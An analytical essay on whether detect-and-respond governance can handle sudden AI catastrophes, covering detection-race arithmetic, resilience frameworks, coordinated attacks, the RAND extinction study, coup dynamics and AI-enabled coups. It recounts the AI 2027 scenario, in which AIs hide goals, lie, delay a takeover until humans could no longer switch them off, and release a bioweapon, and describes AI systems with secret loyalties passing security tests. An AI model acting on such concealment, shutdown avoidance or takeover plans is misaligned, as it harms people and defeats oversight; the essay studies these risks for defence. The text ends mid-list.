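# Sudden, One-Time AI Catastrophes and the Limits of Detect-and-Respond Strategies

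## The race between detection and escalation, and what it assumes

Societies deal with most dangers by noticing harm and then acting on it. For example, doctors report an unusual illness and a health agency traces its source, or a bank spots fraudulent payments and freezes the accounts. This approach, called detect-and-respond, takes little effort while nothing is wrong, and nobody has to guess in advance which dangers are real. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on it.

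The weak point of detect-and-respond strategies is a catastrophe that comes suddenly and only once. A *decisive event* is a single event, or several simultaneous ones, that does irreparable damage almost as soon as anyone can see harm. Writers on AI risk have proposed several candidates, including attacks on many targets in the same hour, a small group or an AI system taking control of a state, and a capability that becomes dangerous before anyone has measured it. None of these has happened. People disagree about whether a society that is good at noticing and fixing problems would be ready for one.

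### A comparison of times

Three quantities matter. *Detection time*, D, runs from the start of a harm until someone able to act recognises it. *Response time*, R, runs from that recognition until countermeasures take effect. The *point of no return* is the moment after which no available response restores the earlier situation, and T is the time from the start of the harm until that moment. Responders succeed if

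D + R < T

This comparison is the *detection race*. Both terms on the left matter, but people tend to forget the second. In the early hours of 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 702 hijacked his own aircraft and told ground control, so the hijacking was easy to detect. But he landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

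The inequality has a forerunner in computer security. In *Time-based security explained*, Schwartau (1998) proposed measuring a network's security in time, as an alternative to the "fortress mentality" that a high enough wall keeps intruders out. A system is secure when P > D + R, where P is how long a protection holds, D is the time to detect an intruder and R is the time to react. Bank vault makers already rate their metal this way, by how long a torch of a given temperature takes to burn through it.

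Nobody can rate a firewall that way, so Schwartau cautiously sets P to zero and calculates the exposure time, E = D + R. In his example, thieves smash a jeweller's window. The alarm registers the break within a second and the thieves expect two minutes before the police arrive, so the shop's exposure is 121 seconds. For a company network, he allows ten seconds for detection, two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to reach a keyboard and two to fix the problem, a total of nine minutes and ten seconds. The owner must then work out how much damage an intruder could do in that time.

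A jeweller can sensibly rely on a fast police response, since thieves can carry only so much in two minutes. But this depends on losses growing with time. If someone threw a bomb through the window, cutting the response from two minutes to one would prevent none of the damage.

Losing the race also does not necessarily lead to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly compares the time between deployments of consequential new AI capabilities with the time needed to assess each one and respond adequately. When the first is shorter, regulators may fall behind. The paper cautions that this mismatch does not prove the safeguards inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and developers can hold a system back until controls are ready. The race between detection and escalation likewise shows what response can achieve, but it shows little about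 protections already in place, except that a good one makes T longer.

### Why the race matters to "AI as normal technology"

The most developed case for relying on response is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, as electricity did. AI methods may improve in leaps, but they argue that a method does little good or harm until someone builds a product on it and firms reorganize their work around that product. Regulation and safety concerns slow adoption further in consequential fields. Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff", the idea that AI could race from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. They want the main strategy against catastrophic risk to be resilience rather than nonproliferation, which limits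 how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on T being long, though they do not write this as an inequality. Fast adoption would shorten T, and they grant that safety regulation would be harder if people adopted AI so quickly that regulators could step in only once it was too late. They had seen no such adoption in consequential tasks. Their model of good regulation is the response to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading may have played a part. Regulators put new curbs on trading afterward, including circuit breakers, and could do so because the market had survived.

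Slow adoption protects only against harms that depend on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in a May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, noting that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change their habits. For deliberate misuse, they rely on the balance between attack and defence, and on the steps that an attacker must still complete in the physical world. Someone planning a biological attack must obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and have practical know-how that no text conveys. Those steps take time, which defenders can use if they monitor the steps rather than wait for the first patients.

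*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, disputes the gradual picture. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, eventually producing systems capable enough to overturn every estimate of what AI cannot do. That would shorten T in many fields at once. T stays long wherever harm depends on adoption if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but that does not establish how long T is for attacks.

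### What resilience means, and how much of it needs detection

Narayanan and Kapoor take their definition of resilience from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), who define it at its simplest in *Resilience* as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". In their fuller definition, a resilient system keeps essentially the same function and structure through shocks. In their example, an electricity network's resilience to a storm depends partly on how few homes lose power and partly on how fast the company reconnects them.

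Marchant and Stevens compare resilience with three older tools of technology governance. Risk analysis and precaution try to prevent harm, while liability makes somebody pay for it afterwards. Resilience also deals with harm after it happens, though people have to prepare for it beforehand. It relies on trial and error: society tries the technology, watches for problems and corrects them. Its measures include procedures for finding and answering problems early, such as monitoring a product once it is on sale, and fallbacks, such as stockpiles and redundant systems.

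They concede in a parenthesis that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. They would put experiments that make the H5N1 influenza virus more contagious under the strictest precautions, if anyone is to do them at all. For artificial intelligence they recommend resilience, with early detection and "kill switches", because they consider the danger from superintelligence diffuse and distant. They based this on how far off the danger seemed in 2017 and did not argue that it would be reversible when it came, so their case weakens as AI systems grow more capable.

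A newer scheme makes it easier to see where detection enters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations, divides resilience into four functions. Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe before it occurs. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock, recovery restores normal function afterwards, and adaptation changes society so that later shocks do less damage. The examples in the table are from that review; the last column sorts the functions by their dependence on detection.

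| Function | Against a biological attack | Against a cyberattack | Must someone notice the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences | Multi-factor authentication, patching of known weaknesses | No |
| Absorb | Contact tracing, quarantine, early-detection networks | Network segmentation, automated shutdown, backup infrastructure | For some measures |
| Recover | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics | Restoration from offline backups | Yes, though late notice may do |
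| Adapt | Stronger international biosecurity governance | Incident reporting, incentives for better security | Yes, and someone must also understand it |

Multi-factor authentication blocks a stolen password whether or not anyone knows of the theft. DNA screening requires detecting a suspicious order, but this happens before anyone is ill. Only some absorption measures depend on detection. Quarantine cannot start until a doctor recognises an outbreak, whereas a network already divided into sealed segments limits an intrusion even if nobody has noticed it. Recovery can still work when detection is slow, as long as the backups and people who can use them survive.

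"Resilience" includes measures that depend on detection outpacing escalation and measures that do not. An argument that detection cannot outpace escalation applies only to the first group. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well measures of either kind work against AI-related harm, and they drew their examples from precedents that did not involve AI.

### One harm in three shapes

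Suppose a harm starts at 1 unit and doubles every week. Monitors notice it when it reaches 1,000 units, and at 1,000,000 it becomes irreversible. Ten doublings bring it to 1,024 and ten more to 1,048,576, so D is about ten weeks, T about twenty, and responders have about ten weeks in which to act. In general

time left = doubling time × log₂(irreversible level ÷ level at which monitors notice)

The time left to respond falls only logarithmically as the detection threshold rises, which helps defenders. Monitors a hundred times less sensitive than the original ones, which miss everything below 100,000 units, still leave 3.3 weeks. Partial responses also help. With the original monitors, responders who cannot stop the harm but can immediately slow its doubling to every two weeks have twenty weeks instead of ten.

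The same harm could instead grow in jumps, each multiplying it by 100, from 1 to 100 to 10,000 to 1,000,000. The monitors, whose threshold is 1,000, would miss it at 100 and first detect it at 10,000, one jump before 1,000,000. If the jumps are evenly spaced and the average growth rate is the same as before, each takes about 6.6 weeks, so responders lose only a third of their time. Their loss of information is greater. An analyst watching the doubling harm gets a new figure every week and can estimate the growth rate. Here she has one figure and can't tell whether the next jump is six weeks away or will come tonight. Improving the monitors may or may not help. Lowering their threshold from 1,000 to 500 gains no time, but a threshold of 100 would let them detect the harm a whole jump earlier.

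If all 1,000,000 units of harm arrive at once, T is zero and no response is fast enough. This is true even though detection may be instant, since nobody could overlook harm that large. Better monitoring of harm does not help either, because there is no smaller harm to find beforehand.

### What the ten weeks take for granted

The doubling harm leaves ten weeks only because it has several convenient properties, which real harms can lack one at a time.

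The race assumes that the harm is visible. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this varies widely: investigators can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, while researchers still dispute which social ills to blame on social media feeds. A harm can grow openly for years without "someone able to act" recognising it. The equipment used to detect harm can also fail. Marchant and Stevens recall the North American blackout of 2003, in which the failure of one alarm processor escalated until about 50 million people had no power.

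Monitoring depends on a harm being visible while it is still small, so the harm must both grow gradually and show early. Lung damage from inhaled carbon nanotubes, another of Marchant and Stevens's cases, might build up over decades and stay hidden for most of them. The damage from a bomb is easy to see, but it has no early stage.

A detect-and-respond strategy also needs some way to stop the escalation partway through. Schwartau opens his account of time-based security with the Cold War, when the United States had roughly 18 to 22 minutes between a Soviet missile launch and impact. That was enough time to fire American missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them, but the warning did not protect people in the cities, because no one could call back a warhead in flight. T therefore depends on what the defender is trying to save.

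The assumption that is easiest to miss is that there will be a later occasion to apply what was learned from the event. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects frontier AI to cause some incidents whatever safeguards are in place, and treats work on the cyberthreats that followed Mythos, an Anthropic model, as preparation for later generations of threats. This approach is reasonable for a series of similar incidents of bearable size. Marchant and Stevens observe that there is no resilience strategy for the people inside a crashed self-driving car, though engineers can learn from the wreck and protect other passengers. A decisive event puts a whole society in the position of the people in the crashed car. Of the four functions, adaptation suffers most, because all its benefits come on later occasions.

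### Slow erosion with a sudden end

It would be convenient if harms came in two kinds, slow ones that society can catch and fast ones that it cannot. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a reason to doubt it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligent AI brings about an abrupt, large-scale event. She connects this view with the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the word catastrophe for "a single decisive event" and excludes a combination of events that is bad in sum. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions pile up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse that it cannot reverse. (A decisive event in the sense defined earlier is broader than her decisive hypothesis.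 It need not involve superintelligence or threaten extinction.)

Kasirzadeh's thought experiment is set in 2040. AI-made falsehoods have ruined public debate, insecure household devices have given criminals a foothold everywhere, automation has eliminated jobs faster than workers could retrain, and surveillance has destroyed people's trust in government. Each problem alone looks survivable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at the same time. Already unstable markets collapse during the blackouts, and governments facing unrest at home cannot organise a common response. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the mechanism behind this scenario.

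In the worked example's terms, the damage in her story can stay near 1,000 units for years while the threshold for irreversible damage falls from 1,000,000 to about the same level. A monitor that counts damage would show almost no change during that time. Responders have years to rebuild the lost margin before the attack but only hours after it, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether somebody was measuring fragility beforehand.

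Narayanan and Kapoor say their priorities roughly amount to a shift from what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risks to what she calls accumulative ones, with some reservations. They think her account relies too much on attackers, whereas they worry about the present course of capitalism, and they doubt that the result would be existential. But if she is right about the mechanism, the final step could be sudden even if AI is adopted gradually.

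Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and emergency plans that countries have agreed on in advance. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and pool their findings, much as financial regulators look for systemic risk. She leaves open which signals would show these bodies that a system is close to its threshold.

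## Coordinated attacks that do their damage at once

Much of the damage from the cyberattack that ends Kasirzadeh's story comes from its timing. Suppose an attacker can disable fifty targets, and defenders need seven days after the first strike (D + R) to spot the pattern, find the weakness and fix it everywhere else. If the attacker strikes one target a day, the defenders lose seven and save forty-three. If the strikes come an hour apart, the last one lands just over two days after the first, and the defenders lose all fifty.

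A *coordinated attack* is a set of strikes planned together and timed so that none gives the defenders useful warning of the rest. The strikes don't have to land at the same second, as long as they finish before countermeasures take effect. The same attack could therefore be too fast for a health ministry to counter but slow enough for an automatic circuit breaker to respond in time.

### Long preparation, short execution

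A coordinated attack has four phases. During *preparation*, the attacker gathers the means of attack, tests them and puts them in place, without harming anyone. The *trigger* is the order or signal that sets off the strikes. *Execution* is when the strikes do their damage. *Completion* is whatever the attacker still has to do afterwards, such as dealing with survivors or stopping the victims from rebuilding.

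T runs from the start of the harm, so the time to detect and respond begins only when the attack is executed. If an attacker spends three years preparing and three hours executing the attack, defenders have at most three hours.

An attacker who strikes everywhere at once, however, can't learn from early mistakes. If each of the fifty strikes has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. For a 50% chance that all of them work, each strike would have to be 98.6% reliable. That takes rehearsals and spare equipment, which make preparation longer and harder to hide.

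The attacker's odds are poor only if it must disable every target and each strike succeeds or fails independently. At 95% reliability, an average attack would still disable 47 or 48 of the fifty targets. If all fifty run the same faulty software, a method that works on one will probably work on the others.

### The closing attack in AI 2027

The best-known account of such an attack by an AI is fictional. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues, is a detailed forecast in story form with two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has AI systems doing its AI research by 2027. The systems develop goals that conflict with those of the people in charge, and they hide these goals. Researchers catch one system lying and the news leaks to the press, but a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep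 using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The government then deploys its successors throughout the military and among policymakers, and they direct a rapid build-up of factories and robots. According to the published summary, the AI releases a bioweapon that kills all humans once there are enough robots.

The full story describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The attack comes in mid-2030, and most people die within hours. Counting only from December 2027, preparation takes about thirty months. Even if the attack takes a whole day, that is roughly one nine-hundredth of the total time.

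The order of events is a bigger problem for detect-and-respond than their speed. Humans lose control around the end of 2027, but the first unmistakable harm comes in 2030, after the point of no return. T in the detection race is therefore about minus thirty months, and no values of D and R can be small enough, even if the attack is detected instantly. One could object that losing control was itself the harm. In that case, the race began in 2027, and humans lost it because the people able to act never recognised what was happening.

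In the AI 2027 story, the AI could already attempt a coup by December 2027, but it waits because humans could probably still switch it off. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the AIs are "not in a rush" and first make sure that they could survive without people. The human ability to respond therefore delays the attack by more than two years, but only until a response would no longer work. An attacker that can wait will skip every attack that the defenders could have stopped, so their record of successful responses is weak evidence about the attack that finally comes.

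None of this is evidence that such an attack will happen. *AI 2027* is a forecast that used 2027 as the single most likely year for superhuman AI, with median estimates somewhat later. Lifland says the team tried to get the most important points right and then filled in details they considered individually unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI ends up with. He also considers the bioweapon just one possible mechanism, because he thinks the outcome is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs. Objections to the weapon itself therefore have limited force. For example, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues in *My response to AI 2027* that a clean victory is unlikely if defences advance too, and that even a probable partial failure would deter an attack. The scenario depends much more on whether people would hand over so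 much control, and whether they could take any of it back.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides humanity's protection into three layers, which helps to identify the defences that a sudden attack gets past. Prevention stops a catastrophe from occurring, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. Resilience here is much narrower than what Marchant and Stevens describe, and means that some people survive, perhaps because they live in isolation or have several years of stored food, and can eventually rebuild.

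To see how risks get past the response layer, the three researchers sort them into three classes by how much damage has been done when people could first react and how the damage grows from there.

| Class | How the damage grows | Example | Room for response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | It is already global when anyone could first react | Asteroid strike | None |
| Leverage | A small number of steps, at least one of them massive | False alarm that starts a nuclear war | Few chances, but blocking one step may be enough |
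| Cascading | Many moderate steps | Epidemic | Many chances, and early ones are worth most |

In the earlier worked example, the harm that doubles is cascading, the harm that grows a hundredfold at each jump is a case of leverage, and the harm that arrives as a million units at once is large. Coordination can move a danger from one class to another. A failure that spreads from one power grid to the next is cascading, and operators of grids it hasn't yet reached can disconnect them. If someone brings down all the grids in the same minute, no grids are left for operators to protect by disconnecting.

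Large risks leave no chance to react, because response, in this model, begins with actual damage on a smaller scale. An asteroid does no small-scale damage first. Astronomers may see it coming years ahead, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't count that as response, since nothing has yet gone wrong on Earth. They do count work done in advance that can reduce the damage once it starts, so the response layer need not be completely empty, but money spent on faster reaction is wasted.

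Their AI example is an agent that improves itself unexpectedly and kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They class it as leverage, assuming that a single algorithmic improvement sets it off, or possibly as a fast cascade. The attack in *AI 2027* fits "large" better, because it physically harms almost nobody until it harms everybody. The choice of category depends on whether one starts from the algorithmic improvement or from the casualties, and only someone who catches the improvement has a leverage point to block.

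A deliberate attacker can also weaken the response layer before exhausting it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that a cascading risk is harder to stop if it prevents people from cooperating, does not look like a danger, or moves too fast. An epidemic would have these features only by chance, but an attacker can arrange all of them, for instance by cutting communications first so that R grows just as T shrinks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend checking that a disaster would not disable the plans for dealing with it, and warn against keeping instructions for a power cut on a computer.

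The deadliest accident in aviation history shows how one shock can remove the protection against another. A terrorist attack on one airport forced planes to divert to a second. Airports normally keep taxiing aircraft off the runway used for take-off, but the second airport was too crowded to do so, and two planes collided. The terrorists had not planned the collision, but in a coordinated attack, the attackers would try to produce such combinations on purpose.

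### What losing a layer does to the odds

The model comes with a simple formula. The probability p that a given risk causes extinction over some period is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that a catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents recovery for good. Take a risk with a 1% chance of starting, a 10% chance of reaching global scale and a 10% chance of then causing extinction. The total is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

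If response always fails, g is 100% and the total rises to 0.1%. To bring it back to 0.01%, the other layers must together reduce the risk tenfold. Prevention could cut the chance of a start from 1% to 0.1%, or better survival could cut the last factor from 10% to 1%. Alternatively, both could improve by a factor of about 3.2.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest asking how many times a given budget could halve each factor, since halving any of them halves p. A tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings. They add that a probability close to 100% is often much harder to halve than a small one. For most risks they recommend spending on all three layers, because the cheapest improvements in each run out. But for a large asteroid, they would give up on "futile responses" and spend the money on deflecting it and securing food supplies.

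The formula needs care when the danger is an intelligent attacker. Both g and e are conditional, so e must describe the catastrophes that have already got past response, which may not be typical. For example, nine out of ten attackers might be clumsy, with a 1% chance of getting past response and a 1% chance of then killing everyone, while the tenth is highly capable and has a 90% chance at each stage. The average attacker has roughly a 10% chance at each stage. Multiplying these averages by a 1% chance that any attack starts gives the same 0.01% as before. But the correct figure is about 0.08%, because nearly all attackers who get past response are the capable kind.

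Without any response layer, the same mixture gives about 0.10%. In this example, response prevents nine out of ten global catastrophes, which is a very good reason to have it. But it lowers the chance of extinction by less than a fifth, because most of the attackers it stops would have failed to kill everyone anyway. The numbers are invented, and a world with only clumsy attackers would look very different. Still, the example shows how a society's trust in its response to ordinary attacks could be justified even if that response offers little protection against the worst one.

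### Could one attack kill everyone?

So far the last factor, e, has been a number picked for convenience. A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that has long worked on nuclear strategy, tried to find out what would have to happen at that stage and published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that his team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

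The study asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. It did not count the collapse of society as extinction if enough people survived to continue the species. It examined three means that people commonly regard as threats to human existence: nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate.

The team judged nuclear weapons the least likely to cause human extinction and found no plausible way for AI to cause it with them. Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

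They could not rule out pathogens, but killing everyone with one would be hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer reckons that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Survivors would also isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so an AI would have to find those communities and kill them by some other means.

In the climate case, the team worried most about certain industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. A few hundred megatons of them could make the planet uninhabitable. In report passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team calls this a "true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, though it could not see clearly what AI would contribute.

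These findings suggest a trade-off between speed and completeness. A nuclear strike does its worst within hours but leaves survivors. Making the planet too hot to live on would kill everyone, but an attacker would first have to run a huge chemical industry without inspectors finding out. A pandemic falls between the two, with a fast first stage and a long, difficult end. None of the three involves a single blow that both arrives without warning and kills everyone by itself. The trade-off may not hold for every weapon, and the RAND team expected that a capable attacker might combine several methods so that each could make up for what another lacks.

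The team also drew up four things that an AI would need in any of the three cases:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice the plan
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers

Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. The last matters most for timing, because power stations and data centres need people to run them. An AI that killed most of humanity before it could run them itself would probably shut down before it killed the rest. The AIs in *AI 2027* spend years acquiring this self-sufficiency. RAND and *AI 2027* disagree about how likely any of this is, but they agree on what an attacker would have to do during the preparation phase.

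Vermeer takes some comfort from finding that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult to carry out. He also thinks it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development and instead favors reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the dangerous gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety research.

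Reasons to think that people would survive as a species don't apply to smaller disasters, which can also be irreversible. After a full nuclear exchange, there might be years to prevent human extinction but no time to save the cities. The report also warns that a small, impoverished population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so a catastrophe that doesn't kill everyone at first could still lead to extinction later.

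### Control before completion

The sharpest criticism of the study is that an attacker may not need to kill everybody, since those who take power by force rarely do. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, makes this argument in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or about 0.01%, and the country then surrendered. The Observatory also objects that the study considered only three methods, when a superhuman AI might find others.

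The figure makes the attacker's task look easier than it was. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, so the figure leaves out the soldiers who had already died and, more importantly, the army that was there to occupy the country. An AI without a comparable force could not count on a surrender. But the example shows that ending resistance can take a tiny fraction of the deaths that extinction would. A commenter on the reply defended RAND on the ground that it had deliberately limited its study to extinction, which is a fair description. That limit also means that the study's reassuring findings apply only to extinction, which an attacker might not need to hurry once resistance had ended.

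The Observatory argues that once an AI is firmly in control, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time. Survivors on remote islands are a much smaller obstacle to an attacker who has centuries than to one who must finish before the defenders recover. Judging by RAND's evidence, an attack probably can't kill everyone at once. But the attacker only has to move quickly until people can no longer respond, and it might reach that point with few deaths or none.

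## Sudden seizures of control

A coup can end people's ability to respond while killing very few of them. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes a failed attempt in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital, Niamey, fought troops loyal to the ruling junta for several hours before the defence ministry claimed that security forces were back in control. If the attackers had won, the same army, police and ministries would have been taking orders from different people the next morning.

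The soldiers fighting in the capital were obvious to everyone, so D was close to zero. A coup affects the other term, R, because plotters target the organisations a government would use to respond. After an earthquake or an epidemic, a government still has those organisations, however badly it uses them. If a coup succeeds, the plotters hold the power to reverse it and also decide how the state responds to whatever happens next.

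### Even odds once a coup is in the open

Political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne maintain a widely used list of coups. Their 2011 paper, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, includes only illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. *Coups and regimes*, which uses a later version of the data, gives 491 attempts and 245 successes, almost the same success rate. Powell warned on the dataset's page in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming, so the exact figures may change.

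Powell and Thyne's list counts only attempts that reached open action, which is where the detection race starts, so the plotters' even odds of success may understate how often governments defeat them. The list leaves out plots and rumours because the press often misses them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can say whether they would have gone through with it. The true ratio of stopped plots to open attempts is unknown, but if governments quietly stopped nine real plots for every one that reached open action, they would be defeating 95% of plotters.

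Powell and Thyne also exclude self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers that the constitution does not allow. They removed 52 such events from their list of candidates. The 49.7% figure therefore does not cover seizures by people who already run the government, who have less to overthrow.

The outcome of a coup is rarely final. Niger's junta took power in 2023, promising to defeat jihadist insurgents, but the violence got worse. Ben Hammou argues that junior officers and frontline soldiers suffer the harms of that war with little say over how commanders fight it, and frontline soldiers were among those who tried to seize power in 2026. A junta depends on soldiers to keep it in power, and they can change their minds. This keeps most coups from being decisive events in the full sense, though the result may be another coup rather than the return of the old government.

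### Why officers join

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh studies what decides the outcome of a coup attempt once it has begun, using 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They looked after themselves and their soldiers by joining the side they expected to win. Singh therefore disagrees with scholars who had treated coups as elections among the powerful, which the more popular side wins. He also disagrees with those who had treated them as battles, which the stronger side wins, because both sides want to rule the country and so hold back from a fight that could become a civil war.

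That makes a coup a *coordination game*, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as Singh is quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Choosing the losing side is very dangerous, and officers can't easily tell during a coup which side that is. So plotters seize the main radio station and announce that they have already won and that the army is behind them. Officers who believe this expect their colleagues to join, so they join too, which makes the announcement true. Singh calls this "making a fact". He argues that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers because the claim is more believable from a general.

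The same process can also defeat a coup. In August 1991, the plotters in the Soviet Union had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But according to Singh's account, summarised in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey, called off their attack on the parliament and soon gave up.

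Orbach, a historian of coups, thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. In February 1936, rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Almost nobody could defy him, because they considered him divine. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major television station, as Singh might have advised, but President Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Sutton (2016), in a review also called *Seizing Power*, objects that Singh's worldwide data support the theory through only two correlations, with the leaders' rank and with the results of past coups, and that generals may succeed more often simply because they command more troops.

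The Japanese and Turkish cases still fit a coordination game fairly well, since waiting officers learned from the emperor's order and Erdoğan's broadcast that the rebels had not won. The cases show that this signal can come from outside the army. They also show that a defender can respond fast enough by changing what the undecided expect of each other, without having to defeat the rebels' forces one by one. This can take minutes if someone the undecided trust is still free to speak.

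### One person in a hundred

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example that explains why such events are so hard to predict. In it, 100 people in a square might start a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of zero breaks a window unprompted, the person with a threshold of one follows, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

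If the second person's threshold is two instead of one, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51, and the number of rioters falls from 100 to one.

In general, let F(k) be the number of people with a threshold of k or less. The crowd grows while F(k) is greater than k and stops at the first k where F(k) = k. In the first group, F(k) = k + 1 until everybody has joined. In the second, F(1) = 1, so the riot stops at one person. But F(2) = 3, so if a plotter at a radio station falsely reported two rioters, the riot would start again and spread to all 100 people.

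An analyst who interviewed all 100 people but slightly misjudged one of them could predict a riot that never happens or miss one that does. Measuring general discontent helps even less. Good Authority's reviewer once judged a coup in Lesotho unlikely because surveys showed that most citizens rejected military rule, but conceded after hearing from Singh that this reasoning was wrong.

Granovetter chose his numbers to make the contrast as sharp as possible. With several people at each threshold, one person's hesitation would usually change nothing. Defenders can also break the chain at many points. If the person with a threshold of 49 refuses to join, the riot in the first group stops at 49 people.

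### Coups without people to refuse

In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without such support, including in established democracies. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. All of these people can refuse, but an AI system that can do their jobs might not.

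Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a coup could happen. First, a head of state or a general could openly replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader, perhaps arguing that the change saves money or keeps up with a rival country. Second, the head of an AI company could build *secret loyalties* into its systems. The systems would pass security tests, enter the armed forces, and later act on that person's behalf. A few military units of these systems might be enough, since small forces have carried out coups before when others failed to intervene. AI systems that do AI research could also pass the loyalty on to their successors. Third, a few people in a company or government might have exclusive access to AI far better than humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and could use it to build up their power until a coup was feasible.

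Suppose a coup needs 60 of Granovetter's 100 people, and machines loyal to the plotter hold 60 of the positions. The machines all have a threshold of zero, so they can act at once. Neither the thresholds of the other 40 people nor an emperor's broadcast would make a difference. There would also be no tired frontline soldiers to mutiny later, as some did against Niger's junta in 2026. AI could therefore make a coup faster and much harder to undo, and the second change may matter more.

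The argument depends on AI replacing nearly everyone whose refusal could stop a seizure of control. If a robot army still needed human mechanics, fuel suppliers and power engineers, those workers could strike. But they would have to do it after the seizure and under threat, which is much harder than an officer staying in barracks for a few hours during a coup.

Most of the proposed safeguards apply before anyone attempts a coup:

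- AI developers should write and enforce rules against helping with a coup, and these should bind the company's own leaders and staff.
- They should have their systems audited for secret loyalties and secure them against tampering.
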